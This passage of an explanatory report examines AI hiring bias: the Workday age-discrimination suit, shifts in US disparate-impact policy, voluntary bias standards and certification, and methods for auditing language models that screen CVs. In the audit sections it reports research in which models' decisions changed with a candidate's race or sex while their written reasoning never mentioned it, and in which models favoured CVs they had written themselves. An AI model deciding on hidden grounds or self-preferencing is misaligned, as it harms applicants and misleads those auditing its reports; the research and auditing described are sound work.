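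In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on age, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and did so by alleging a single policy that affected everyone: the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday later argued that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law. AARP, a charity for older people, opposed that position, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). The age claim was still pending in November 2026. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that Judge Lin had also refused in June to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

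The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer enables and configures them separately. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

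Workday's point about configuration is serious, and it also weakens the case for New York's pooled audits. If customers' settings differ so much that a court must examine each job separately, a pooled ratio is a poor guide to how the tool works for any one customer.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs get rejected, so this comparison is weak evidence. For example, employers with the feature might advance 10% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones, while employers without it advance 10% of both. The impact ratio for older applicants would be 0.5 with the feature and 1.0 without it, yet at least 90% of older applicants at either kind of employer would report a rejection.

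The better comparison needs each applicant's age, which is missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and also declined to give an opinion on causation. The largest case about AI hiring thus depends partly on a bias test that nobody currently has the data to run, though the plaintiffs may find other evidence, such as graduation dates on résumés.

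### The federal retreat and the states' reply

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). The EEOC, which had supported Mobley's theory of vendor liability, moved away from disparate-impact cases. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion then added a constitutional argument for the policy. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The opinion presumes that criminal background checks, among other practices, are job-related.

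The opinion does not bind courts or state governments, but lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies.

If courts adopted the opinion's reasoning, however, a low impact ratio would be much weaker evidence. The opinion also presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, and a vendor would surely describe its scoring tool as an aptitude test. The claimant would have to show that the tool had no plausible connection with the job, or that the employer had refused an alternative that worked just as well and cost no more. The claimant would also have to isolate the practice that caused the gap. An audit of a single tool could help because it separates the tool's effect from the recruiters' decisions.

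The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination. The constitutional objection is to government pressure to classify people by race, and the Supreme Court does not treat age as a suspect classification. The opinion's argument therefore does not apply to the age claim in *Mobley*, the only claim in that case on which the court has so far allowed a collective action.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general published a reply, the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. California, Illinois and New York signed it, but Colorado did not. It argues that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. It also recommends that organisations collect data to make sure their practices are fair, which seems to support testing. The guidance creates no new rights or obligations.

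The attorneys general are right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote the three-step disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. Their position would be much weaker if the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution bars the federal government from pressuring employers into racial balancing. The Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, so that ruling would also threaten state laws that create the same pressure.

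### Is it legal to correct a biased tool?

*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, raises a problem for bias audits. An employer that changes its software because too few Black applicants passed has arguably made a decision because of race.

On New Haven's lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), an impact ratio of 0.54. The Supreme Court accepted that this was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. But the city did not have sufficient reason to throw out the results, because it lacked strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. An employer whose audit reports only impact ratios would be in the same position.

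The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci* by arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that stopped using zip codes to advance more Black applicants would be discriminating against the White applicants who lost out. The office also comes close to arguing against bias audits themselves when it objects that employers often cannot know whether a practice has a disparate impact until they study it by race, which brings race into almost every hiring decision.

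In *Ricci*, the Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. New Haven's mistake was to discard the results after firefighters had studied for months and taken the exam. A vendor that tests and retrains its software before selling it discards no one's results, because no applicant has a score yet.

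The third step of a disparate-impact case also gives employers a reason to look for better alternatives. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps that step and even treats refusing an equally good alternative as a sign of discriminatory intent, so choosing the alternative can hardly be unlawful.

How an employer corrects the tool still matters:

| Change after a bad audit | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Add points or lower the cut-off for one racial group or sex | Title VII has expressly banned this since 1991 |
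| Discard results that applicants have already earned, because of race | Disparate treatment under *Ricci*, unless there is a strong basis in evidence for expecting liability |
| Drop a criterion that doesn't predict performance, for all future applicants | Probably lawful, especially if the employer can show that the criterion was useless |
| Choose the version with the smallest racial gap from several equally accurate ones | Probably lawful under *Ricci*, but open to the Office of Legal Counsel's objection about motive |

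The last row is the hardest case. Suppose two versions of a tool are equally good at finding capable staff, but the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 with one and 0.90 with the other. An employer that picks the second version because of its racial results is still using a tool that applies the same rules to every applicant. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether the Constitution limits such choices. An employer that drops a penalty for career breaks has a stronger defense if its own records show that people with career breaks do the job just as well, because it would have had a reason to change the tool even if the audit had found no gap.

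## NIST, ISO and IEEE standards on bias

Illinois makes employers liable for biased software but doesn't tell them how to test it. California courts may consider the quality of a bias test, but no regulation describes how to run one. A company in either situation can borrow a method from a standards body. The main documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; two international bodies that publish AI standards jointly as ISO/IEC; and the IEEE, an engineers' professional association. The documents are all voluntary, and none sets a minimum impact ratio.

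### NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For bias, mapping means working out whom a system might treat unfairly. Measuring means testing for unfair treatment and documenting the results, and managing includes deciding whether to go ahead with the system. Governing covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three functions. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk a company should tolerate.

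NIST set out its view of bias in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Statisticians call a result biased if it is systematically wrong, so that the errors don't average out. NIST considers this definition too narrow for AI. A tool that perfectly copies the ratings of managers prejudiced against women makes no errors by that definition, but it still rejects capable women. NIST therefore recommends looking beyond the data and the software to the institutions and people around them. Despite its title, the report is guidance and not a standard.

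The generative AI profile, a supplement to the framework, is more specific about testing. NIST released it in July 2024, according to the framework's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile suggests benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and counterfactual tests. If a language model feeds into a decision such as whom to interview, the profile also suggests comparing outcomes across groups. It lists several measures for this but doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

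NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Bias testing isn't on that list, but companies that base their procedures on the current text can't be sure how much of the material on bias will remain. The framework's name could also change. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?*. The order did not change legal definitions for now, and NIST still listed the framework under its old name the next day.

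NIST does not certify companies against the framework. A vendor that advertises its software as "NIST-compliant" is giving its own opinion or that of a consultant it paid.

### ISO/IEC's measures and tests

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027, describes ways to measure bias, including comparing selection rates and comparing error rates. These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. As a technical report, TR 24027 provides information but sets no requirements. A company can use it to find a suitable measure, but can also use it to pick a measure that makes its tool look less biased.

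ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, goes further. It covers software that sorts cases into categories or predicts numbers, as most résumé scorers do. Under the final draft, whose wording changed slightly before publication, a company must decide how much error it will tolerate before it evaluates the system. It must justify that choice in writing, and any criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical. It then has to test in three stages:

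1. It checks the training data for each group at risk, looking for imbalances, missing records and poor representation.
2. It runs the model on separate test data and compares how often the results are correct for each group.
3. It tests the whole system, with users where appropriate, because recruiters may trust a score too much or misread the screen.

The draft also addresses the shortage of data on race and sex. In its example, a developer trains a credit-rating system on data that exclude gender, but keeps each person's gender in a separate label used only for testing.

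If the system is more accurate for some groups than for others, the company must tell the people concerned and explain the difference, but it doesn't have to close the gap if its own criteria allow it. This test compares accuracy, whereas the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so a tool like the one for welders, which had equal error rates but an impact ratio of about 0.53, could easily pass it.

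One suggested remedy is to train a model to predict accurately while maximising the average impact ratio across groups. But an average can hide a low ratio for one group. For example, ratios of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6 average about 0.87. Another remedy is "decoupled classifiers", or different models for different groups. A US employer that scored Black and White applicants with different models would probably violate Title VII's ban on adjusting scores by race. ISO/IEC calls its techniques "agnostic of context", and a company can't assume that they are lawful wherever it operates.

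European standards bodies have also adopted TS 12791, as CEN/CLC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Its catalogue entry lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following it doesn't seem to give the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards give under the AI Act.

### IEEE's bias profile

A company that follows IEEE 7003-2024 keeps a "bias profile", a record of how it considered bias while developing and using a system. The standard also gives guidance on choosing the data used to check for bias, and on setting and communicating the limits within which the company has shown that its software works. IEEE (2024) offers the standard free, while ISO charges 135 Swiss francs for TS 12791.

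For example, a vendor might have tested a tool only on applicants for office jobs in the United States. If the profile states this, a hospital in Canada that is hiring nurses would know not to rely on the results. The hospital would still have to run its own test.

The IEEE working group distinguishes harmful bias from "productive bias", meaning preferences that a system is supposed to have, such as a hiring tool's preference for people who can do the job. But a company can label almost any preference productive, including one for unbroken work histories, and only evidence about job performance can show whether the label is right.

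The law firm DLA Piper (2025) offers help with bias profiles and also offers bias testing under attorney-client privilege. These services can conflict, because a profile is useful for showing customers and others what the developer tested, but showing them a privileged report could forfeit the privilege.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

When companies say their AI is "certified", they most often mean certified to ISO/IEC 42001. This standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists among these requirements a risk assessment and an assessment of each system's impact, including on fairness. Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that any organisation that wants a certificate must follow the main clauses. However,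 the organisation sets its own objectives, and no clause specifies a measure of bias or a limit on it.

| Document | Measure and threshold | Who can certify against it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | Suggests measures, sets no threshold | NIST certifies nobody | Framework under revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Describes measures, sets no threshold | Nobody, as it has no requirements | 2021 text still current |
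| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Company chooses and justifies both | An auditor can check a company against it, but ISO/IEC's rules for AI certifiers don't cover it | First edition, from 2024 |
| IEEE 7003 | Company chooses | An auditor could check the bias profile | Active |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company sets its own objectives | Certification bodies | First edition, from 2023 |

Suppose a vendor of résumé-scoring software has a rule that it must compare selection rates by sex for every release and have a committee review any impact ratio below 0.8. The next release selects 160 of 400 men and 84 of 300 women, a ratio of 0.70. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 times. The committee discusses the figure, records that the scores predict performance well, approves the release and orders another test in six months. A visiting certifier will find a written rule, a test, minutes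 and a signed decision, so the vendor can keep its certificate even though its product fails the four-fifths rule.

A rival's tool might have a ratio of 0.95, but the rival can't get a certificate if it has no policy and keeps no records. An employer that chose between the two vendors based on certification would buy the tool with the larger gap.

Certifying a process has one advantage over testing an outcome: it can account for later changes to a system. A New York audit describes how a tool treated past applicants, and a vendor can change the model a week later without triggering a new audit. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must reassess risks and impacts when it makes significant changes. Certificates normally last three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year to check that the company still follows its procedures. These reviews could catch a problem that a ratio calculated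 once a year would miss, provided the company's procedures include a serious test.

A company could also write the four-fifths rule into its release criteria and forbid any release that fails them. The certifier would then have to check whether the company obeyed that ban, so the certificate would offer some assurance about outcomes. Buyers can't tell from the certificate alone whether a company has done this, so they need to ask for the criteria. They should also read the certificate's scope, because a company may certify the management of one product line and sell them another.

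### Who checks the certifier

ISO and IEC write standards but leave certification to certification bodies, which are usually private firms that the applicant pays. In most countries a national accreditation body assesses the certification bodies. The catalogue page for SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, lists the certifier BSI with the British accreditation body UKAS, and the certifier Bureau Veritas with the French accreditation body COFRAC. Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a firm accredited to certify quality management isn't automatically accredited for AI.

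The certifier DQS notes in *ISO 42001 explained* that national bodies are still developing these arrangements for AI. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, and a buyer who doesn't check may not notice the difference.

ISO/IEC published rules for these certifiers in July 2025. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006) adds to a general standard for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it as a checklist. Its final draft is much stricter about conflicts of interest than New York's rule on bias auditors. It bars certifiers from advising a client on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk, and from carrying out the client's internal audits, even under another name. A certifier may point out that a procedure could be better, but may not recommend a specific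 solution.

The audit team must also know about AI methods and the relevant law, though no single member needs to know all of it. The certifier decides how much knowledge is enough. The length of an audit depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI. A vendor with ten developers could therefore get a fairly short audit even if its tool screens a million applicants a year, unless the certifier adjusts for the risk.

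New York has nothing like this for its auditors. But the accreditation body checks the certifier's procedures, the certifier checks the company's procedures, and neither has to calculate a selection rate. ISO/IEC 42006 does allow a certificate to form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products, and such a scheme could require a bias test with a pass mark.

### How buyers turn standards into requirements

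A voluntary standard becomes binding on a vendor when a customer writes it into a contract. The customer can, without any new law, refuse to buy, withhold payment or sue if the vendor doesn't comply. A large customer can also affect what other customers get, because vendors seldom build a separate product for each buyer.

TS 12791 has a section on purchasing that a buyer could use. Under the final draft, a developer must provide information on aspects of its system that can affect bias, such as unrepresentative samples. A developer that withholds anything must disclose how much and justify doing so. A supplier of data must explain where the data came from and how it checked their quality. The information "can include" the results of bias tests, but it doesn't have to. A buyer who only cites the standard may therefore get a description of the training data but no impact ratio.

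In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking state agencies to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against several kinds of harm, including harmful bias. These certifications would be the vendors' own statements, whereas an ISO/IEC certificate comes from another organisation. The state would receive the statements before signing a contract, when it can still choose another supplier. The federal government has its own rules for buying language models.

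A vendor's statement about safeguards is evidence of its process, not its results. A vendor could truthfully describe its testing policy, and attach an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, without revealing that its latest release had an impact ratio of 0.70. To learn the results, a public agency has to ask for the number of applicants and selections in each group, the cut-off and the source of the data. Those figures would still come from other customers' applicants, so the agency could make the purchase conditional on a trial. The software would score the agency's own past applicants at the cut-off it plans to use, before anyone's application depends on the result.

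## Auditing a language model that screens job applicants

A trial on past applicants is useful only if the software will treat future applicants the same way. That is a reasonable assumption for a scoring formula with fixed weights, but not for a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. An employer gives the model a CV and written instructions, called a prompt. The model's answer, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a paragraph about the candidate, depends on much more than the CV.

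### What can change after the audit

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same CV can get different answers on different runs. If a borderline candidate has a 70% chance of a "yes", two runs on that CV will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Researchers often set the randomness, or "temperature", to zero and treat the answers as fixed, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. But in *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran every test twice at the most predictable setting and still found differences, because the systems that run these models also introduce small variations.

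The vendor may also replace the model during the year a New York audit is valid, in which case the records of past applicants would reflect the old model. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that regulations give no guidance on whether small updates require a new assessment.

The employer's settings matter as much as the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a parser, which extracts information from a CV, may be unbiased on its own but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking system and cut-off. For example, a parser might misread the dates on some foreign CVs, which does little harm until an employer instructs the model to reject anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. Neither the vendor nor the employer can see enough of the system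 to audit all of it alone.

Recruiters may fail to correct the model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and others in which 528 people screened CVs with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time. An audit should therefore cover whom recruiters invite to interview as well as what the model recommends.

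### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test suits language models because an auditor can run the same CV repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. Suppose an auditor runs each of 1,000 CVs under two names, one common among White Americans and one common among Black Americans. The model invites 310 candidates under the first name and 280 under the second.

| | Invited under the second name | Rejected under the second name |
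|---|---|---|
| **Invited under the first name** | 260 | 50 |
| **Rejected under the first name** | 20 | 670 |

The impact ratio is 280 ÷ 310, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The difference is also not statistically significant on the usual z test: z is about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. But that test assumes the results come from 2,000 different people, and the model actually read 1,000 CVs twice each.

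McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores the 930 CVs that got the same answer under both names and looks only at the 70 that did not. If the name made no difference, these should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With *b* CVs invited only under the first name and *c* only under the second, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (50 − 20)² ÷ 70 ≈ 12.9

Anything above 3.84 is statistically significant by the usual convention, and chance alone would produce a value of 12.9 or more less than one time in 1,000. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 12.0 here and supports the same conclusion. The name changes some decisions, which is evidence of disparate treatment even though the impact ratio looks acceptable.

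Some of the 70 changes may have happened by chance rather than because of the name. The auditor can check by running each CV twice under the same name. If 40 of the 1,000 decisions still change, the model may be flipping about 20 decisions in each direction by chance and rejecting another 30 people because of the second name. The employer should also worry about the 40, because whether those candidates got an interview depended on chance.

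Comparing more than two groups requires extra care because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of scores, even when they vary only by chance. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly reported a substantial disparity because the gap across six groups of names was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs under the same name. For random scores that follow a bell curve, the average gap among six is 2.25 times the average gap between two, so an unbiased model would have produced nearly the same result. The correct comparison is with the gap among six runs under one name.

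Swapping names does not detect the effect of criteria that look neutral, such as a penalty for career breaks, and deleting names does not remove that effect. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found that removing names and pronouns from real applications had little effect on the adverse impact ratios. An auditor therefore needs both the name test and the selection rates of real applicants.

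### Early experiments with names

Two studies from 2024 swapped names on applications and got opposite results. In one of them, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how closely a CV matches a job description. They put different names on more than 500 CVs, compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and counted the closest 10% as selected. White names did significantly better than Black names in 85.1% of the tests, and White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

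The White names in those tests were also more common than the Black names, as they are in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose names that appear about equally often in a large collection of text, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models seem to have reacted partly to how common a name was.

The names an auditor should use depend on the purpose of the test. Equally common names are better for finding out whether a model reacts to race itself. Names with their natural frequencies are better for predicting what will happen to real applicants, because a model that penalises rare names will hurt any group whose names are rarer.

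Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each, covering four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored higher than White ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to obey anti-discrimination rules or withheld the interviews. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

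Impact ratios alone would have been hard to interpret. On the original applications, GPT-3.5 gave the top score of 5 more often to Black and Hispanic candidates than to White candidates, but it gave a score of at least 4 more often to White candidates. Either gap could have been caused by chance or by real differences in qualifications. Only the name swap could show that the model was reacting to race.

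### Realistic prompts can bring bias back

The prompt mattered much more in Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They warned every model not to discriminate, which worked well with short, simple prompts. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

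Adding details about Meta to the prompt widened the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, so those statements did not explain it.

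An auditor who tests a simplified prompt could therefore clear a tool that discriminates in use. Reading the model's explanations would not help much either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Altering the models internally worked better. The researchers located the patterns of activity that correspond to race and sex, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the model read each CV. This usually cut the gap to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5, with little loss of general ability in most models. But this method requires access to the model's inner workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

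### Results from 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates per model and about 6,000 real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. It invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

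Most of these racial gaps are too small for an ordinary audit to find. In the example with 1,000 CVs and 70 changed decisions, a gap below about 1.6 points would not have been statistically significant. Small gaps can still matter when the model invites few candidates. A three-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.94 if the model invites 50% of one group and 47% of the other, but only 0.70 if it invites 10% and 7%.

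Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to stop models from discriminating first made them overcorrect, and that newer methods have brought some models closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the evidence for the early overcorrection comes from a single 2023 model. Their prompts gave the employer, job title, location and date but no job description, so the models had little information about what the job required.

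Morla and colleagues tested four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, white men's names scored lowest wherever the researchers found a reliable effect, but the effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the typical variation between runs.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate. They tested six small open models and explicitly stated each candidate's sex or race. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates, and the effects were large. In the tests on sex, the job titles also changed, for instance from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The titles stayed the same in the tests on race.

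| Study | Software tested | How the test signalled the group | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Names with natural frequencies | Mostly White and male candidates |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight chat models | Names and pronouns in full applications | Mostly women and minority candidates |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open chat models | Names, or college affiliations | Black and female candidates, when prompts were realistic |
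| Gao and colleagues | Fourteen chat models | Names on short profiles | White and male candidates in the 2023 model; Black and female candidates, or nobody, in most later ones |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Six small open models | Sex or race stated outright | Depended on the job advertisement |

The results differ partly because the tests used different kinds of model. Developers usually give chat models extra training to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, while embedding models learn only to represent and match texts. The tests also used different names. Morla and colleagues warn that a name signals social class and familiarity as well as race, so no name test isolates race completely.

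Even closely related models can favour different groups when given different tasks. GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates when Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate full teaching applications, but White candidates when Gao and colleagues gave it short profiles and asked for a yes or no. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but a shift from favouring White people in old models to favouring Black people in new ones cannot fully explain the results. An auditor cannot tell from published research which group a particular tool will disadvantage, and Title VII protects White and male applicants as well, so the auditor has to look for gaps in both directions.

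### Does a summary count under New York's law?

Some employers use a language model to summarise each CV and leave the decision to a recruiter. New York's law covers only tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, label, ranking or recommendation. A summary that calls an applicant an excellent match probably counts because it is hard to distinguish from a recommendation, while one that only lists past jobs and qualifications probably does not, although the model still selects what to leave out. Even an evaluative summary is covered only if the employer relies on it heavily enough. A recruiter who reads nothing else probably relies solely on the summary.

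Nghiem and colleagues tested whether names affect such summaries. They generated almost a million summaries from invented CVs, using four models and names from eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the candidate suited the job. The factual sentences barely changed with the name, but the fourth sometimes did. For one chief executive's job, the candidate was credited with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

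Two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The researchers counted how often the same CV under two different names received scores on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

| What the scoring model read | Decisions that differed, GPT-4o-mini | Decisions that differed, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The original CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
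| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the scoring models read only the evaluative sentence, no group had much of a consistent advantage, but more decisions differed between names. Impact ratios would therefore look acceptable, because people in every group gain and lose about equally often. Letting the models read the facts as well reduced the problem, but the evaluative sentence still influenced some scores. Human recruiters might react differently from the scoring models.

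Much of this instability came from chance. When changing the name sharply altered the wording, running the same name again also altered it sharply in between 72% and 88% of cases. Running every CV twice and sending those with unstable results to a person could therefore be an inexpensive safeguard that requires no information about anyone's race.

If New York's law does cover a summary, an auditor would have to record which candidates the recruiter moved forward after reading it, because the summary itself has no selection rate.

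### Signals other than names

Deleting names does not hide a candidate's background. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, but neutralising the models' internal patterns for race reduced the gap, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

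Auditors rarely test for disability bias, and New York does not require them to. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models the kind of voluntary disability disclosure that many employers request on a form. Among otherwise identical candidates, the models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer can prevent this by not giving the model the form, though a CV may still reveal a disability.

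*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,820 hiring scenarios from six models for harmful language about disabled candidates. Some kinds of harm, such as treating a candidate as a token, rose sharply when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. An audit that tests disability, sex and caste separately would miss this increase, and few American or European auditors would think to test caste.

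Writing matching CVs for every group takes time, especially if the auditor has to repeat the work for each new version of the screening model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a way to automate it. A set of language models writes neutral CVs, then produces variants that each add a single signal, such as age or disability, without changing the qualifications. An auditor should still read a sample, because the models might accidentally make one variant sound more capable.

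Including CVs with no name also helps. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that adding any name, whatever race or sex it suggested, lowered the scores some models gave certain CVs and raised the scores other models gave them. If an employer removes names from only some applications, this effect could produce a gap that comparing White and Black names would not reveal.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an audit method for tools that use a fixed list of facts about each candidate. The method changes every protected trait and its known stand-ins at once to find the individual decisions that depend on them. On US income data, reviewing the most suspicious 5% of decisions uncovered 55% of the people harmed. The method is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can list every phrase in a CV that hints at age or race.

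### CVs written by a model

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, which can give them an advantage unrelated to their ability. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools became common. Most of the models favoured their own versions over the originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

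Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when everyone uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters. Letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst. With the worst combination of models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. The differences shrank considerably when the scoring model also saw the CV.

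Discrimination law does not protect people for their choice of writing software, but that choice can still cause a disparate impact. Suppose 90% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones use the employer's model to write their CVs, and the model shortlists 32% of the CVs it wrote and 20% of the rest. It will shortlist 30.8% of younger applicants and 22.4% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.73. A test that only changes the names or ages on the CVs would not detect this disparity.

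### Software that talks to candidates or looks for them

Before candidates are scored, some employers use a chatbot to ask them about their skills. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) warn that the chatbot may record fewer skills for people who are modest or write in a second language. They propose checking whether comparable candidates get comparable follow-up questions, and whether the system accepts candidates' corrections. They have not yet tested this in an experiment, but the concern is reasonable because a later audit of the scores would treat the incomplete profile as correct.

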